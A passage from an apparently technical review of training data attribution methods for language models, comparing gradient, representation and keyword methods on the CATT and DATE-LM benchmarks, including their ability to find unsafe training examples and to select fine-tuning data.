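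On the function task without distractors, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and every other gradient method stayed below 0.35 throughout. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. No gradient method's recall exceeded 0.32 on the routing rules. The number of different facts had less effect.

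Part of the problem is the loss function. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, which is −log p for a token with predicted probability p. Write f for the token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Cross-entropy then equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and its derivative with respect to f is −(1 − p). By the chain rule,

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−f)

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p times as long, the same factor as in TRAK's formula. A token that the model predicts with probability p = 0.99 therefore contributes almost nothing to the document's cross-entropy gradient. The log-odds gradient doesn't shrink in this way, because its length with respect to the model's raw output scores is always between 1 and √2.

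Once a model has learned a fact, it tends to confidently predict the words that state it, so cross-entropy gives those words very little weight. Less predictable details, such as which object an example mentions, keep larger gradients. In one document about a routing rule, the names of objects scored highest with cross-entropy gradients, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds gradients, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

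### A few relevant words in a long document

A document's score is normally the average of its tokens' scores, which can hide a strong signal from a few of them. Suppose a document has 200 tokens. Five score 1, and the rest have random scores with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The document's average is then about 0.025. Irrelevant documents of the same length have average scores centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.014. Among 5,000 such documents, about 190 would score above 0.025 by chance.

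Averaging only the ten highest token scores separates the documents much more clearly. The relevant document scores about 0.73 and a typical irrelevant one about 0.41, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

Yu and colleagues tested both changes with Grad-Dot on a model trained on 50 functions, with 50 documents per function and an equal number of distractors. A random ranking of these 5,000 texts would have a recall of 0.01.

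| Training loss used for gradients | All tokens | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Standard Grad-Dot did no better than chance, while Grad-Dot with both changes found every document. Across all the configurations tested, the two changes together raised average recall by 72 percentage points for Grad-Dot and by 35 for TrackStar, and the gains for four other methods fell in between. The routing rules remained harder. The best results there came from keeping more tokens, but an analyst with real data has no list of correct documents to help choose how many to keep.

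### When finding the right document isn't the same as finding influence

CATT counts a document as correct if it states the fact, but such a document doesn't always have a large effect. As with the two copies in the section on TracIn, removing one of 50 documents that teach the same fact may change almost nothing, so a low score for each could be an accurate estimate of its leave-one-out effect.

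The distractors are also less clearly irrelevant than the benchmark assumes. Training on "The output of g7(12) is v7" could make v7 a more likely answer after "The output of f7(67) is". If so, a high score for the distractor would be a retrieval error but a correct estimate of influence, and recall can't distinguish it from a score that overestimates influence.

Switching to log-odds also changes what Grad-Dot estimates. Another training step on a document will hardly alter a word that the model already predicts with probability 0.99, so a prediction of the next step's effect should include the factor 1 − p. Removing the factor makes more sense for finding which documents taught the model the fact. Words that the model now predicts confidently probably had low probabilities when training began, and the log-odds gradient restores some of the weight they had then. TracIn was among the methods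 that stayed below 0.35 even with eight checkpoints, although using earlier checkpoints might be expected to restore some of that weight too.

Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, an existing fact-tracing benchmark, to test whether the improvement extends to influence. They removed the training documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how much its accuracy on the facts fell. The table gives the results for the largest number of documents removed, averaged over eight seeds.

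| Method | Fall in accuracy, standard score | Fall in accuracy, modified score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| Grad-Dot | 7% | 23% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

The modified score uses log-odds for all three methods, and only the ten highest-scoring tokens for Grad-Dot and EK-FAC. TRAK has no separate token scores in this version. Nearly all of the improvement came from switching the loss to log-odds. After that switch, restricting the scores to the top ten tokens changed the fall in accuracy in this causal test by at most six points, sometimes for the worse, although selecting tokens made a large difference to retrieval on CATT.

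The modified Grad-Dot also remained well behind standard EK-FAC, despite perfect recall on one version of CATT, so correcting for curvature still helped in this test.

### Why keyword search wins some fact-tracing tests

BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. It doesn't use the model, so it can't measure which documents influenced the model. Yet it performed strongly throughout CATT, because the query and the relevant documents share unusual words. In the setting with 50 functions and 5,000 texts, the name f7 appears in only one text in a hundred. The distractors share more of the query's phrasing, but BM25 gives those common words little weight.

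*DATE-LM* includes two tests that show how much BM25 depends on word overlap. The first uses FTRACE, where each query has ten training examples that state the same fact, often with some of the same words. In the second, the researchers consistently replaced each of 20 entities with a wrong one in half of the training examples about it. For example, they might replace Italy with Canada, so that a cheese created in Italy now comes from Canada. If the model then wrongly answers that an Italian businessman died in Canada, a good method should find the training examples with the same substitution. These are about different people and things, so they share few words with the query.

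For each query's fact in the first test and each altered entity in the second, the researchers also removed the ten highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Representation similarity is the cosine between the model's internal activations at the last token of each text. Recall is the share of relevant examples that appear in the top 50. Each answer rate is the share of queries that the retrained model still answered as before, so a lower rate indicates that the removed examples mattered more.

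| Method | Recall, true facts | True answers after removal | Recall, altered facts | False answers after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.866 | 0.393 | 0.313 | 0.273 |
| Representation similarity | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.202 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.013 | – | 0.226 | 0.325 |
| GradSim | 0.257 | – | 0.626 | 0.010 |
| LESS | 0.036 | 0.293 | 0.491 | 0.230 |

BM25 was by far the best at finding the true facts, but GradSim and representation similarity each found twice as many of the altered ones as BM25 did. GradSim also beat Grad-Dot in both tests, in the two smaller models as well. This is consistent with the tendency of long gradients to dominate inner products.

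In both tests, how well a method retrieved the examples that stated a fact did not match how much removing its top-ranked examples changed the model's answers. LESS found under 4 per cent of the examples that stated the true facts, yet removing its top ten reduced the model's accuracy more than removing BM25's top ten. With the altered facts, GradSim and representation similarity had almost identical recall, but the false answers nearly disappeared after removing GradSim's selections and remained in a fifth of cases after removing those of representation similarity.

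These retraining experiments did not include a control with random examples removed. They also used queries that the original model had answered the same way in all five attempts, so some answers would probably have changed in any new model. The absolute rates are therefore hard to interpret. Comparisons between methods are still informative, but they depend on the model. In the smallest of the three models, with one billion parameters, the share of false answers was about the same, between 12 and 13 per cent, after removing the examples chosen by GradSim, LESS or representation similarity.

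### Unsafe examples and safe look-alikes

*DATE-LM* also tests whether attribution can find unsafe training data. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones, fine-tuned a model on the mixture, and ranked the training examples by their similarity to other unsafe conversations. They then made the task harder by adding 66 to 121 safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals to answer harmful requests.

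The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. The results in the table are averages over three sources of unsafe data. All methods use Llama 3.1 8B except WildGuard, a separate language model trained to recognise unsafe content.

| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
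| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| GradSim | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The look-alikes hardly affected WildGuard, but the similarity methods often ranked safe refusals as unsafe. Deleting the top-ranked examples would therefore remove some that teach the model to refuse. *Form Over Content* mentions related earlier research in which gradient matching against harmful data selected lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

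The choice of query matters even more. In the main test, the queries used unsafe responses taken from the data sets. When the researchers used the model's own unsafe responses instead, GradSim's result fell from 0.647 to 0.006 for one source and from 1.000 to 0.003 for another. Both lower results are no better than a random ranking. The test used only one model, Pythia-1B, but the failure is worrying because people often want attribution to explain something a model wrote.

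High retrieval scores didn't guarantee a safer model either. On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, representation similarity scored 0.980 without look-alikes, and LESS scored 0.767. The model trained on all the data gave fully harmful responses to 60.0 per cent of requests. When the researchers retrained it without the 30 examples that representation similarity ranked highest, the rate was 74.0 per cent. Without the 30 that LESS ranked highest, it was 55.3 per cent.

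An increase in harmfulness from removing correctly identified unsafe examples would be surprising. Random variation between training runs is a likely explanation, since the reported averages cover repeated responses but not repeated training. The apparent advantage of LESS could also be partly due to chance, though LESS had the lowest rate of harmful responses on the other two sources for this model, which is some evidence in its favour.

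### Choosing data without finding a cause

A third group of tests in *DATE-LM* uses scores to choose training data. For each of three benchmarks, the researchers selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on those examples. RDS+ is a version of representation similarity that averages over all the tokens in a text. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
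| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| GradSim | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

GradSim and LESS did slightly worse than random selection on all three benchmarks. Many of the differences were small, and the three random selections varied by 1.5 points on MMLU. Still, the results do not support the idea that selecting by gradients yields better data, and computing the gradients took almost twice as many FLOPs (arithmetic operations) as computing representation similarity.

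This conflicts with the original LESS experiments, where selected data beat random data by about three points on average. *DATE-LM* used a newer model, a different pool and only one checkpoint for the gradients, any of which could explain the difference. Format could also contribute if it helped identify useful examples in the original pool but not in the new one, though neither experiment tests this.

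Gradient similarity did a little better in a pretraining test. The researchers chose 100,000 web documents from a million and continued training a partly trained one-billion-parameter model on them for 200 steps. Starting from the later of two checkpoints, the model averaged 50.26 on seven benchmarks with documents chosen by either GradSim or BM25, 49.83 with random documents, and 50.63 with documents chosen by a simple classifier that rated educational value. Repeating a run with a different seed changed the average by no more than 0.1, so the gain over random selection is probably real. But selecting documents with GradSim took about ten hours, while training on them took an hour and a half on the same number of chips.

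As of July 2026, DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* contained almost no entries beyond the paper's own results. GradSim with the largest model led the factual attribution ranking, just ahead of representation similarity, while Grad-Dot with the same model came last of 19 entries. GradSim came last of six entries in the fine-tuning data ranking. Two dedicated classifiers led the unsafe-data ranking that included safe look-alikes. Some of these tables rank results from different models together, so an entry's position depends on the model as well as the method.

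### How far the methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* tests whether methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, and word overlap pick out the same documents. If they did, an analyst could use whichever was quickest to compute. The paper fine-tunes seven language models on each of five data sets and compares 12 methods across these four kinds, using 1,000 documents per data set.

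One test measures how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two random documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only between methods of the same kind. The only pair of different kinds to exceed 65 per cent was word overlap and text embeddings. Gradient scores and text embeddings also had almost no rank correlation. Using keyword or embedding search to narrow the set of documents before computing gradients is therefore risky, because it could discard the ones with the highest gradient scores.

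The study also found that gradient similarity predicted these pairwise choices well for influence functions, even though the two measures had negligible rank correlation over all documents. The paper suggests that two methods can give the same result for which of two documents matters more, yet rank the full set differently.

That explanation doesn't quite work. For a single query, Kendall's τ, a common rank correlation, is the share of document pairs that two methods order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. The pairwise test can learn to reverse one method's scores, so its accuracy should be about (1 + |τ|)/2. An accuracy of 75 per cent therefore corresponds to a τ of about 0.5 or −0.5. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero suggests that the two methods agree on some queries and rank documents in roughly opposite orders on others. A reversed ranking would present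 the most helpful documents as the most harmful, so the methods would not be interchangeable.

A negligible correlation is also surprising because the study computed its influence functions with the DataInf approximation, and Wei and colleagues found that DataInf's scores were nearly proportional to Grad-Dot's.

The researchers then read the nearest neighbours of selected documents. In mathematics and code, documents with similar gradients often had the same structure, such as breaking a problem into steps or giving a block of code with no introduction. In factual data sets, they more often had answers of the same type. Gradients, internal states and text embeddings also tended to group refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cut-off date. The model responds in a similar way in both, although the subjects are unrelated.

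These observations are broadly consistent with the effect of answer format, but they suggest that gradients reflect more than whether an answer is a letter or a word. They come from a small number of examples inspected by hand. The study also measures agreement between methods rather than their accuracy, and two methods can agree because they make the same mistake. It doesn't retrain any models to find out which documents had the most influence.

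### Replacing the query example with a concept

A query based on one example reflects everything about that example, including its subject, wording and format. To find out why a model is rude, for example, an analyst would have to choose a particular rude answer, and the ranking might then depend on that answer's length or layout. Averaging over many examples helps only if they differ in those respects.

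*Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the query example with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. If v is that direction and a is the activation vector for some input, v · a measures how strongly the concept is present. The gradient of v · a can replace the gradient of a test loss in Grad-Dot or an influence function.

Such a query no longer depends on the probability of a particular answer. But this fixes the problem only for the query's gradient, since each training example's gradient still comes from the loss on its own words, in their original format. The direction could also pick up other differences between the examples used to find it. If all the rude answers were short and all the polite ones long, it might represent length as much as rudeness.
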